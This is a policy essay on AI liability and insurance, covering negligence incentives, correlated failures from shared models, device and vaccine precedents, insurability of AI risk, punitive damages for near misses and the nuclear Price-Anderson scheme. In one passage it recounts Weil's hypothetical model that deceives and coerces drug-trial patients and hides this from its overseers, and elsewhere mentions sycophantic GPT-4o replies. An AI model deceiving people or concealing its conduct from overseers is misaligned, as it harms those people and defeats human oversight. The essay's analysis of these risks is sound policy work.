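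However, a developer that runs no tests will struggle to show that it took care. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented a model's dangerous behaviour. The developers have all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. OpenAI's answer to the Raine family, for example, relies on GPT-4o having passed tests related to users' mental health. Negligence law thus gives developers a much stronger reason to have good test results on file than to look for bad ones.

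Publishing the test results is riskier still, as American medical device regulation shows. From 1999 to 2019, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let the makers of about 100 kinds of device report many problems in summaries that it did not release to the public. Galasso and Luo compared these 5.8 million hidden reports with the public ones. Lawsuits were more likely where there were more public reports, but not where there were more hidden ones. The FDA had set up the system to reduce paperwork, and people in the industry told the researchers that companies did not commonly use it to hide serious injuries. Still, an AI developer deciding whether to publish figures on users in distress could conclude that publishing them would make lawsuits more likely.

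Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that did not look for a harm, disclose it, or hire independent evaluators. Extra damages do little to deter a company that cannot pay the ordinary ones, so Ramakrishnan also raises the possibility of making directors personally liable after a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan doubts that liability can give developers good reasons to investigate even with these changes, and concludes that regulators will have to require investigation.

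### Why nobody pays for concentration

Deployers also affect the size of a correlated failure, because each chooses which model to use. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that firms can each make a sensible choice and all end up worse off. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that ranks candidates more accurately. The human evaluators make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each picks the highest-ranked candidate still available.

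Suppose there are three candidates and only one is worth hiring. A human evaluator ranks her first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 61% of the time. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her. (The figures assume the Mallows model, one of the models of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan consider, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order.)

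| | Rival uses a human evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human evaluator | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.5% | 43.9% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. Yet when both use it, each has a 43.9% chance of hiring the good candidate, compared with 44.2% if both had used people. When the algorithm ranks her last, neither firm hires her, whereas a second human evaluator might have corrected the first one's mistake. The loss in this example is tiny, and it would disappear if the algorithm were much more accurate. Any loss is surprising, though, because the algorithm is better than the people it replaces and has not malfunctioned.

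Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved a limit on such losses in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. With any number of firms and sources of advice, the best possible total value of the people hired is at most twice what the firms achieve when each pursues its own interest. (The Kleinberg of the earlier paper is Jon.)

The proof compares the people hired under the best arrangement with those hired under the selfish one. If firms in the selfish arrangement have already hired people worth half the best total, the result follows. Otherwise, people worth more than half the best total are still available when the firms that would ideally have hired them choose. Those firms could get candidates at least as good, on average, by switching to the advice they would use in the best arrangement. In equilibrium no firm can gain by switching, so the selfish arrangement must be worth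 at least half the best one.

The result assumes, roughly, that each source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Without this assumption, the loss has no limit. A faulty update can violate the assumption by making a model prefer the worse answer to a whole class of questions. The theorem is therefore fairly reassuring about ordinary use of a shared model, but much less so about the failures that lead to mass torts.

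Using several suppliers does not necessarily prevent correlated failures. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank real résumés and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3% (0.75^20). Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the models' shared mistakes explain only part of the difference.

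No defendant is liable for this concentration. A clinic that chooses the most accurate model available has taken reasonable care, and may have reduced the risk to each of its patients. The danger comes from thousands of such choices combined, but a tort claim requires proof that a particular defendant acted wrongly and injured a particular person. A developer does not act wrongly merely because many clinics use its model. A victim in case B would also have difficulty arguing that concentration caused her injury, since her own risk would have been the same 0.1% in case A.

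Yet concentration worsens the effect of the asset cap. Suppose five developers with independent risks divide the 10 million users equally, and each has $2 billion. A failure at one would injure 200,000 people, with claims totaling $2 billion, which the developer could just afford. Together, the five would expect to pay $100 million a year, compared with $20 million for the single developer. However, if the five had only $2 billion between them, their expected payments would still total $20 million.

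Splitting the market also makes precautions more expensive. If every developer needed its own $50 million programme, the five together would spend $250 million to prevent $100 million of expected harm. One large developer can spread the cost over all 10 million users. This is an advantage of concentration, but only if the developer stands to lose enough to make the precaution worth buying.

Making models fail independently can also be costly, because it can take more training data. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the amount needed grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of how rare the joint failure must be, so lowering the allowed rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 would roughly double it. A deployer has little reason to pay for this data, because its competitors' customers would share the benefit.

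### What happened to medical devices

Most of the evidence on how companies respond to product liability comes from industries other than AI. In one case, lawsuits drove suppliers out of a whole market. Vitek, the leading producer of a type of jaw implant, went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied Vitek with a polymer and had far more money. As similar lawsuits over breast implants spread, suppliers of polymers and silicone stopped selling to implant makers of all kinds.

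Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants to see what happened to products not involved in the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which had better access to foreign suppliers. This suggests that the shortage of materials mattered more than any general fear of implants.

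In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had not helped design or make the implants. Implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimated that the lost devices cost the public at least $4.1 billion a year, though they did not subtract the value of any injuries avoided.

AI developers are in a similar position to DuPont because they sell a general-purpose model to many small deployers. If a start-up that runs a therapy chatbot goes bankrupt, its users will look for a richer defendant. A developer that earns little from such start-ups may find it cheaper to refuse their business than to make its model safe for therapy. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers might withdraw. Withdrawal would prevent some injuries, but patients would also lose good therapy apps.

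Lawsuits against manufacturers themselves seem to do less damage. Galasso and Luo's later study followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020, during which 16 of them faced more than 215,000 federal lawsuits in total. During litigation, a defendant was about 40% less likely to apply to the FDA to sell a new product in the affected category. Its competitors in that category slowed down about half as much. Companies did not hold back products in other categories, and applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. Lawyers may have caused part of the slowdown, since they often warn clients that redesigning a product during a lawsuit can suggest the old design was defective.

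Some evidence suggests that the litigation also made devices safer. Defendants filed more safety-related patents while it lasted, and deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported with their later devices. The researchers did not know how often doctors used each device, so the smaller share could instead reflect doctors choosing different devices for their sickest patients. The patent results do not have that weakness, and together the two findings are reasonable evidence that lawsuits improve designs. But these companies were responding to injuries that had already happened, so their behaviour is poor evidence that a developer in case B would spend the money needed to address a danger that may never have hurt anyone.

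Some earlier studies examined how the threat of liability affects innovation before any lawsuit. Galasso and Luo describe a 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore, which found that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research and development. Galasso and Luo's own 2017 study found fewer medical device patents in states that had made doctors harder to sue. Neither result fits the common claim that liability generally stifles innovation, although the 1993 result might have another explanation, since companies with riskier products might spend more on both insurance and research for other reasons.

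### Damage to a company's reputation

Bad publicity can hurt a company even if no victim files a claim. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that companies fear the harm a lawsuit does to their reputation more than the damages themselves. The size of the reputational loss seems to depend on who was harmed. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts, and estimated that they lost more than seven times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. But a 2005 study by Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found that companies that had broken environmental laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, which leaves little to attribute to reputation.

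One explanation is that investors avoid a company that has deceived investors, while people who live beside a polluted river may never have been the polluter's customers. Chatbot users are customers, so a developer should lose business when they learn that its model has hurt people. That threat is weaker for sycophancy, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated flattering replies more highly. It is also weaker when companies settle in secret, as Character.AI and Google did.

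Reputation can partly make up for missing claims and unproved causation, since customers can leave without proving anything in court. It does not make up for the asset cap. In case B, the failure would already have bankrupted the developer with $2 billion in assets, so its owners would lose nothing more from the damage to its reputation.

### Vaccines and the risk of too much deterrence

Vaccines are the standard example of a useful product that liability nearly drove off the market. In the early 1980s, American parents began to sue the makers of the DTP vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The Supreme Court recounts in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that plaintiffs filed only nine such suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated that its potential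 liability was 200 times its annual sales.

In 1986 Congress created a programme that compensates people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault, and gave manufacturers broad protection from lawsuits. Galasso and Luo cite a 2004 study in which the economist Amy Finkelstein examined three policies that encouraged the use of existing vaccines, including this programme, and found a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* argues more broadly that innovative technologies often have limited liability, citing Covid vaccines and SpaceX's rocket launches.

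The economic argument against strict liability is that a company may have to pay for all the harm it causes while earning only part of the benefit it creates. Suppose a medical chatbot provides health benefits worth $500 million a year, earns its developer $60 million, and causes $100 million of independent injuries. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $40 million a year and withdraw the chatbot. The public would avoid $100 million of harm but lose $500 million of benefit.

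The developer might instead keep the chatbot and train it to refuse difficult questions, such as Ramakrishnan's example of what dose of a common medicine is safe. Such refusals also hurt people, but someone who took the wrong dose because the chatbot would not answer is unlikely to sue.

Gabriel Weil replies that governments should subsidise the benefits of AI and let developers pay for the harms. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision about any particular question. The government would have to pay extra for each kind of useful but risky answer, and it is unlikely to know enough to set the amounts. Negligence law deals with part of the problem more simply, because a developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing for the injuries that remain. But juries can mistakenly find a careful developer negligent, and even a careful developer has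 to pay its lawyers.

The vaccine precedent also gives only partial support for protecting AI developers from lawsuits. Vaccine makers need a regulator's approval before they can sell a vaccine, and the programme that protects them from lawsuits also pays the people they injure. Protecting AI developers without similar measures would leave injured users to bear the losses themselves.

Too much deterrence is mainly a danger in case A, where the developer may pay for all the harm it does. If the medical chatbot's injuries followed the pattern of case B, a developer with $2 billion would expect to pay only $20 million and would release it for a profit of $40 million. That is the right decision if the chatbot is worth $500 million a year to the public, but the developer would also release it if the benefit were only $80 million, less than the $100 million of expected harm. The asset cap reduces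 expected damages by the largest share for developers whose failures would cause harm far greater than their assets, whether or not their models do enough good to justify the risk.

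## Insurance and liability rules for losses a developer cannot pay

A surgeon who could never pay a $5 million judgment buys malpractice insurance, and an injured patient collects from the insurer. A developer with $2 billion that might cause $10 billion of harm could also try to buy insurance. Insurers can cover thousands of surgeons cheaply because one surgeon's mistake doesn't make the others' more likely, but they lose that advantage when their customers all use the same model, because one flaw can cause losses for many of them at once.

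### Why insurers need independent losses

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 clinics a policy that pays $1 million if the clinic's chatbot injures patients, and each clinic has a 1% chance of claiming in a year. Claims average $100 million a year, or $10,000 per clinic. If the clinics' failures are independent, the standard deviation is about $10 million, so the insurer needs $130 million to pay every claim in all but about one year in 500. Most of that money comes from premiums and the rest from investors. If the investors want an extra return of 5% a year for the risk, each clinic pays about $10,140.

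Now suppose that all the clinics use one model, which has a 1% chance each year of injuring patients at every clinic. Claims still average $100 million a year, but the insurer needs $10 billion available to pay them. To give investors the same return, it has to charge each clinic about $57,000, nearly six times the clinic's expected loss. An insurer that charged $10,000 and held little capital would look profitable in 99 years out of 100. In the other year it would go bankrupt, and neither it nor the clinics could pay the claims in full.

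Insurers cover some disasters that strike many customers together, such as hurricanes in Florida. They buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) from companies that also cover unrelated disasters, such as earthquakes in Japan and floods in Germany. A popular AI model has customers in all three places, so one fault could cause losses in all of them at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a hurricane has an outside cause and a measurable strength, while a faulty model has no obvious scale of severity.

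Spreading the risk over different models is difficult too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the models that businesses use, and cites the sycophantic GPT-4o update as an example of a shared failure. The paper gives two reasons for hope: each company runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and most businesses that build on a model keep a backup from another supplier. A backup helps when a model goes offline, but much less when the model keeps giving fluent, dangerous answers, because a clinic using it doesn't know to switch.

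### Fifty-five threats and 26 insurance products

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products to find out what insurers say they cover. The products were 14 policies or add-ons written for AI, six ordinary types of insurance such as cyber cover, and six exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 pairings, mostly from insurers' public materials. They recorded whether the product expressly covered the threat, expressly excluded it, left coverage unclear or had no public position on it.

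Insurers had taken a visible position on 461 pairings. They claimed to cover the threat in 52.7%, left coverage unclear in 27.5% and excluded the threat in 19.7%. They also claimed that eight products covered hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact. But no product covered the losses that one model supplier's failure could cause across many customers. It was unclear whether ordinary cyber insurance or two of the AI policies would pay even a single customer after such a failure.

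Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the only new insurance problem among the threats they studied. They found that it fails three of six conditions for insurability: losses are not independent, the maximum loss has no clear bound, and customers could not afford the premium. The lack of a bound is less serious for insurers because they can limit what each policy pays, but this leaves the remaining losses with the victims.

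The study measures what insurers advertise better than what they cover, because it counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, even though the contract might contain exceptions. The researchers therefore call their 52.7% an upper bound. They had no claims data, and their snapshot dates from May 2026. The threats also come largely from catalogues of security risks, which deal more with hackers than with chatbots that flatter their users. A companion study of 3,054 reported incidents found little relation between what insurers cover and what goes wrong. Seven products covered gradual decline in a model's accuracy, which appeared in none of the incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent type.

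### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI on 1 January 2026. Insurers can add them to a business's general liability policy, which normally pays when a customer is injured. Leung and colleagues coded Verisk's exclusions as covering only three of the 55 threats, but the phrase "arising out of" could extend them to many more if courts read it literally. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion, which they coded as covering 39.

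Many older policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026 such "silent" cover accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. If a telehealth company's chatbot harms a patient, the company may have cover that its insurer never meant to sell. As exclusions spread, more deployers will have only their own assets to pay claims, and their victims will have more reason to sue the developer.

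Some insurers now explicitly cover AI risks. Munich Re has insured companies' guarantees of their models' performance since 2018. Armilla launched a liability policy in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. Testudo started selling cover that month, and Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched a policy for small businesses in March. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million, still the highest limit Trout and colleagues reported in July. Even if a developer could buy that policy, it would cover 0.5% of the $10 billion of claims in case B.

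Trout and colleagues think that coverage limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers share data, standards and tests, though Cristian Trout works for AIUC, which has a commercial interest in that forecast. For now, they recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations and systemic defects. This would remove cover for the correlated failures that deployers can do least to prevent. The exclusion would also be hard to apply, because the insurer would have to show that the fault lay in the model and not in how the deployer had set it up. The patient would have to wait for compensation while the insurer blamed the developer and the developer blamed the deployer.

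How much an insurer pays also depends on how the policy defines an event. Suppose a telehealth company's policy pays up to $10 million per event and $50 million a year, and a faulty model injures 1,000 patients who each lose $100,000. If the failure counts as one event, the insurer pays $10 million of the $100 million in losses. If each conversation counts as a separate event, it pays the annual limit of $50 million. After the September 11th attacks, insurers fought over whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two, with billions of dollars at stake.

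Investors could take on some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest, but investors lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. Leung and colleagues explain that nobody has agreed on a suitable trigger for AI. A bond triggered by any rollback would have paid out after the April 2025 update, whatever the insured losses were, but would have paid nothing during months of slightly bad advice about drug interactions.

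### Strict liability and near misses

Someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger must pay for the injuries that result, even after taking reasonable care. *Your AI Breaks It?* by Weil uses these examples to argue that this rule, called strict liability, should also cover the most advanced AI. Judges may hesitate to extend the rule to AI on their own. Ramakrishnan points out that they have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, and that the American Law Institute's latest summary excludes activities in common use from the rule.

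A legislature could instead adopt *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the campaign group Future of Life Institute that would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. An event would qualify if it killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused at least $1 billion of property damage. Harm over any 12-month period could be added together, which would help the scattered victims of a chatbot. The bill would also ban forced arbitration and stop developers from shifting liability to deployers by contract. But it would not cover a million people who each lost $300 to bad financial advice, and none of the provisions the institute lists requires a developer to hold insurance or capital.

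In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil agrees that a developer can't pay for a large enough catastrophe, and proposes charging for the risk before one happens. In his example, a model running a trial of a risky drug has trouble recruiting patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its overseers. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the model carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the hundred patients receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

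Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm the developer could not pay for, $2 billion in the example. C_P is the plaintiff's own loss and C_T is the total expected loss of everyone the developer could afford to compensate, so C_P / C_T is $100,000 / $10 million, or 1%. E_P measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is linked to the catastrophe. If a precaution that halved the injury would cut the catastrophic risk by 10%, E_P is 0.2. E_A is the average of this measure across all injuries. If E_A were 0.4, the plaintiff would receive half as much, or $10 million.

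The last ratio is meant to stop developers from removing the warnings without removing the danger. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that developers might try this. For instance, a developer could train its model never to deceive trial patients but leave its willingness to deceive its overseers unchanged.

### What a jury would have to estimate

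Juries often value a plaintiff's injury, but they have no experience estimating the chance that a model would have caused a trillion-dollar catastrophe, and the award depends directly on that estimate. If one expert says 0.2% and another 0.02%, each patient receives either $20 million or $2 million, depending on which estimate the jury accepts.

Weil answers that regulators face the same uncertainty, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen how the model failed. But under the formula, the jury must estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it before the failure. The jury can use the failure to decide which dangers to investigate, but shouldn't let it change the estimate of how likely they were, which removes much of the advantage. Weil suggests that safety researchers could test whether a model can cause each kind of catastrophe, and how likely it would be to do so.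 Such tests would give the jury more evidence, but they could easily miss a danger that nobody had thought of.

The law is another obstacle, because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness. The Supreme Court also suggested in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that they should rarely reach ten times the compensatory award, and in Weil's example they are 200 times that award. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that the awards would have the intended effect even if courts allowed them. Small injuries closely linked to a catastrophe may be hard to find, judgments would vary widely, and a developer might conclude that money was better spent on good lawyers than on safety.

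The proposal also would not work for catastrophes that arrive without a warning case, as Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability*. Case B is such a catastrophe, because it hurts a million people in one year and nobody before then. A gradual release could reveal the flaw while few people were using the model, but the developer might then face punitive damages even though releasing gradually had limited the harm. To avoid discouraging gradual releases, a jury would have to base N on the number of people whom the developer had decided to expose.

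### Testing the rules on a 1% risk

Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability partly because it gives a developer no financial reason to choose a release with a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage over a more profitable one with a 1% risk of $5 trillion, if either loss would bankrupt it. Under negligence, the developer might keep its assets by choosing the safer release and persuading a jury that it had been careful. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers could use this argument to promote safety inside the firm, whereas strict liability would leave more of the decision to executives and programmers.

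The size of each incentive depends on numbers that Ramakrishnan doesn't give. Suppose the developer has $500 billion, and the safer release raises its chance of convincing a jury from 10% to 40%. It expects to save 0.3 × 0.01 × $500 billion, or $1.5 billion. That is a substantial reason to choose the safer release, though it is far less than the extra $40 billion of expected harm from the riskier one. The saving would be smaller if jurors refused to believe that anyone who had caused $1 trillion of damage had been careful.

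Weil's punitive damages can give the developer a stronger incentive to choose the safer release than either rule does. The expected harm is $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the riskier one, and the developer could afford to pay either sum as damages after a smaller accident. If such an accident were certain, the developer would save $40 billion by choosing the safer release. If it had a 10% chance, the expected saving would fall to $4 billion.

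A court could try to correct for this by multiplying the awards by ten. The formula seems to require it, since C_T is the *expected* loss, but Weil also suggests estimating C_T from the harm the model has actually done. Larger awards help only if the developer can pay them. With a 1% chance of a warning case, the awards would have to be $1 trillion and $5 trillion. The developer could pay neither, so Ramakrishnan's objection would apply again.

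| Rule | What the developer expects to save by choosing the safer release |
|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $0 |
| Negligence | $1.5 billion |
| Punitive damages, warning case certain | $40 billion |
| Punitive damages, 10% chance of a warning case, awards not increased | $4 billion |
| Punitive damages, 1% chance of a warning case, awards increased 100 times | $0 |

Ramakrishnan's example is therefore a good argument against strict liability alone, but a weaker one against Weil's whole proposal. The choice between negligence and punitive damages depends heavily on how often an expensive warning comes before a disaster, and there is little evidence on that for AI. Under either rule, the victims of the disaster can recover no more than the developer has left.

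### Capped liability with compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers of dangerous models to buy insurance or show that they have enough capital to do without it. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a scheme based on compulsory insurance for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The developer's liability for them would be strict (victims would not have to prove carelessness), exclusive (victims could sue only the developer) and limited (the law would cap the total).

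Exclusive liability means that victims do not have to sue every company in the supply chain, and insurers do not have to cover the same loss several times. Trout justifies it by arguing that the developer can usually prevent harm most cheaply, especially as models act more independently. That reasoning fails when a telehealth company's fine-tuning created the flaw. The company would then have less reason to test its own work, because the developer would pay for the harm.

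A liability cap helps developers less than it may appear to, because bankruptcy already limits what they pay. Trout would set the cap well above the developer's likely assets and insure the full amount. Using the same calculation as for the clinics, insurance for the full $10 billion in case B would cost about $570 million a year if the insurer had to keep all of that money available. A $4 billion cap would reduce the premium to about $230 million but leave victims with up to $6 billion of uncompensated losses. An insurer with a lot of unrelated business could charge less with or without the cap. Without any cap, though, the premium might force useful models off the market along with dangerous ones.

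Compulsory insurance can also restore the developer's reason to take care. With $2 billion in assets and no insurance, the developer in case B would not spend $50 million to remove the danger, but it would if doing so saved a premium of $230 million. This works only if the insurer can tell that the precaution has been effective and lowers that developer's premium, rather than charging every developer the same price.

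Trout also expects insurance to correct for excessive optimism. The developers most willing to release a risky model tend to be those that most underestimate the risk, and a premium makes them pay now based on an outsider's estimate of it. Insurers would have good reasons to investigate the risk because they would have few past losses to rely on and would probably have to pool their money, so they would not compete. Trout bases these expectations on the American nuclear industry.

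### How the nuclear scheme pays

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited liability for nuclear accidents, partly because electricity companies would not build reactors without a limit. Each large reactor site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country must contribute a retrospective premium, so called because it falls due only after the accident. The maximum is about $158 million per reactor for each accident, payable at no more than about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, the contributions could total roughly $15 billion. (Trout and colleagues give about $13 billion, which is close to the total before an inflation adjustment in 2023.)

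The owners would need more than six years to pay in full, so victims could wait a long time unless someone lent the fund money. If losses exceeded the total, the Act would require Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it thought necessary to compensate the public. Trout and colleagues describe the government as the scheme's third layer, but for large commercial reactors that layer is a promise to consider further payments rather than insurance.

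Price-Anderson is less strict and less exclusive than Trout's proposal. Victims can sue a reactor's suppliers as well as its owner, although the same insurance covers whichever of them is liable. State law generally determines liability, and defendants must give up most of their defences only after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence".

The largest payout followed the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, in which a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted. Insurers began paying evacuated families within days and spent about $71 million in total on claims and legal costs. In 1996 a federal judge rejected test claims from people with cancer because they had not proved they had received enough radiation. No accident has required the retrospective premiums, so the part of the scheme most relevant to AI is untested. In Japan, compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster has exceeded ¥10 trillion,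 several times what the American scheme could pay.

The scheme's effect on reactor safety is harder to judge. The government used to base its fee for additional cover on a reactor's power output, which Trout notes gave owners no reason to run the reactor more carefully once they had chosen its size. Private insurers had more influence, sending their own engineers to inspect plants and recommend improvements.

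Nuclear plant owners also put pressure on one another. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer they jointly own, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. In one case, after a company ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, which led to the dismissal of two top executives. Because insurance, peer pressure and a strict regulator all influenced the industry at once, its good safety record doesn't prove that insurance alone would make AI similarly safe.

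### One model instead of one plant

After an accident at one reactor, the many owners of other reactors can still contribute. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI. If five of them promised a total of $15 billion, each would have to commit $3 billion. The largest could afford that, as Meta's settlement of about $18 billion shows, but a smaller one might not. If several developers' models made the same dangerous mistake, the companies expected to contribute to the fund would be defendants too. Even if only one model failed, frightened customers and investors might abandon all the developers just when their contributions fell due.

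The victims would also be more scattered. Radiation mostly harms people in a region that officials can map, while a model's users may live in a hundred countries. An American fund might exclude foreign users, and a foreign developer might have no assets in the United States for a court to seize. In *The limits of liability*, Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce one another's judgments.

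Inspecting an AI model would be easier than inspecting nuclear plants in one respect, because a dangerous disposition found in the model's weights is relevant to every user, whereas a cracked pipe is a finding about one plant. It would be harder because models change more often. A reactor keeps much the same design for decades, but OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times in a year, and a certificate for one version is weak evidence about the next. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to rely on repeated technical tests instead of annual questionnaires, and note that developers could supply continuous data on how customers use their models.

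An asbestos insurer could face claims 40 years after selling a policy, but an AI developer can limit the number of victims, and so its insurer's losses, by replacing a faulty hosted model within days. It cannot replace copies that people have downloaded. A developer that stopped paying for insurance after releasing the weights could leave later victims without cover, unless the law required it to keep the policy for as long as people were likely to use the model.

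### Which gap each remedy closes

A developer that cannot pay leaves victims without compensation and has too little reason to prevent the harm. The remedies differ in how much they reduce each problem.

| Remedy | Does it compensate victims beyond the developer's assets? | Does it deter the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Government backstop with flat fees | Yes | No |
| Government insurance with fees based on risk | Yes | Yes, if the estimates are good |
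| Compulsory private insurance | Up to the policy limit | Yes, if the premium rewards precautions |
| Capital requirement | Up to the required amount | Up to the required amount |
| Punitive damages for near misses | No | Only if warning cases are likely |
| Safety regulation before release | No | Yes, for dangers the regulator can identify |

A government can pay for losses that would ruin any insurer. After the September 11th attacks, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which halted building projects and grounded airlines until the government intervened. Congress later agreed to share the cost of future attacks with insurers, who then resumed covering terrorism. Trout and colleagues call this programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it made its beneficiaries less careful. Tran warns that state-backed compensation for AI could let companies keep their profits while the public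 bears the losses, and finds few scholars who want the state to pay for everything.

Trout proposes charging each developer a fee for each large training run, based on the estimated risk. The estimates would come from a survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, the government would reward answers that turned out to be more common than the participants had predicted. This method, known as the Bayesian Truth Serum, is based on the idea that people tend to expect others to share their private views. Developers would still want to understate their own risks, so Trout suggests ignoring each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. This may produce honest estimates, but they could all be wrong, particularly for a kind of failure that has never happened.

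With capital requirements, no insurer has to judge a developer's precautions. If the developer in case B had to raise another $8 billion and keep it in safe assets, its owners would stand to lose $10 billion in a failure, and the $50 million precaution would be worth buying. The extra capital would cost about $400 million a year at the same 5% return, because somebody has to keep the money available with or without an insurer. The developer could not count its chips and data centres towards the total, since their value might collapse after a disaster. But the only outsider checking whether the developer was too optimistic would be the official who decided how much capital it needed.

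Safety regulation can require the $50 million precaution even from a developer with no assets, without waiting for a warning case. Ramakrishnan considers regulation essential because liability can discourage developers from looking for dangers. Weil objects that regulators know less about the technology than developers do, and that nobody can write a set of rules that would make highly capable models safe. This is a good reason not to rely on detailed technical rules, but a weaker objection to requiring independent tests and gradual releases, since a regulator can demand these without knowing how to fix the flaws they reveal.

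Legislators sometimes consider offering protection from lawsuits in return for such tests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government-authorised private bodies certify developers that choose to meet a higher standard, and that certified developers gain protection from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. This might improve safety, but people injured through misuse would lose a source of compensation. Most victims of alignment failures would keep their claims, because they were using the model as its developer expected.

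Regulation and insurance could also support each other. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments share summary scores from classified tests of dangerous capabilities, which private insurers could not run themselves. Insurers could then charge less to cover a model that scored well, which would give developers a financial reason to do more than the regulator required.
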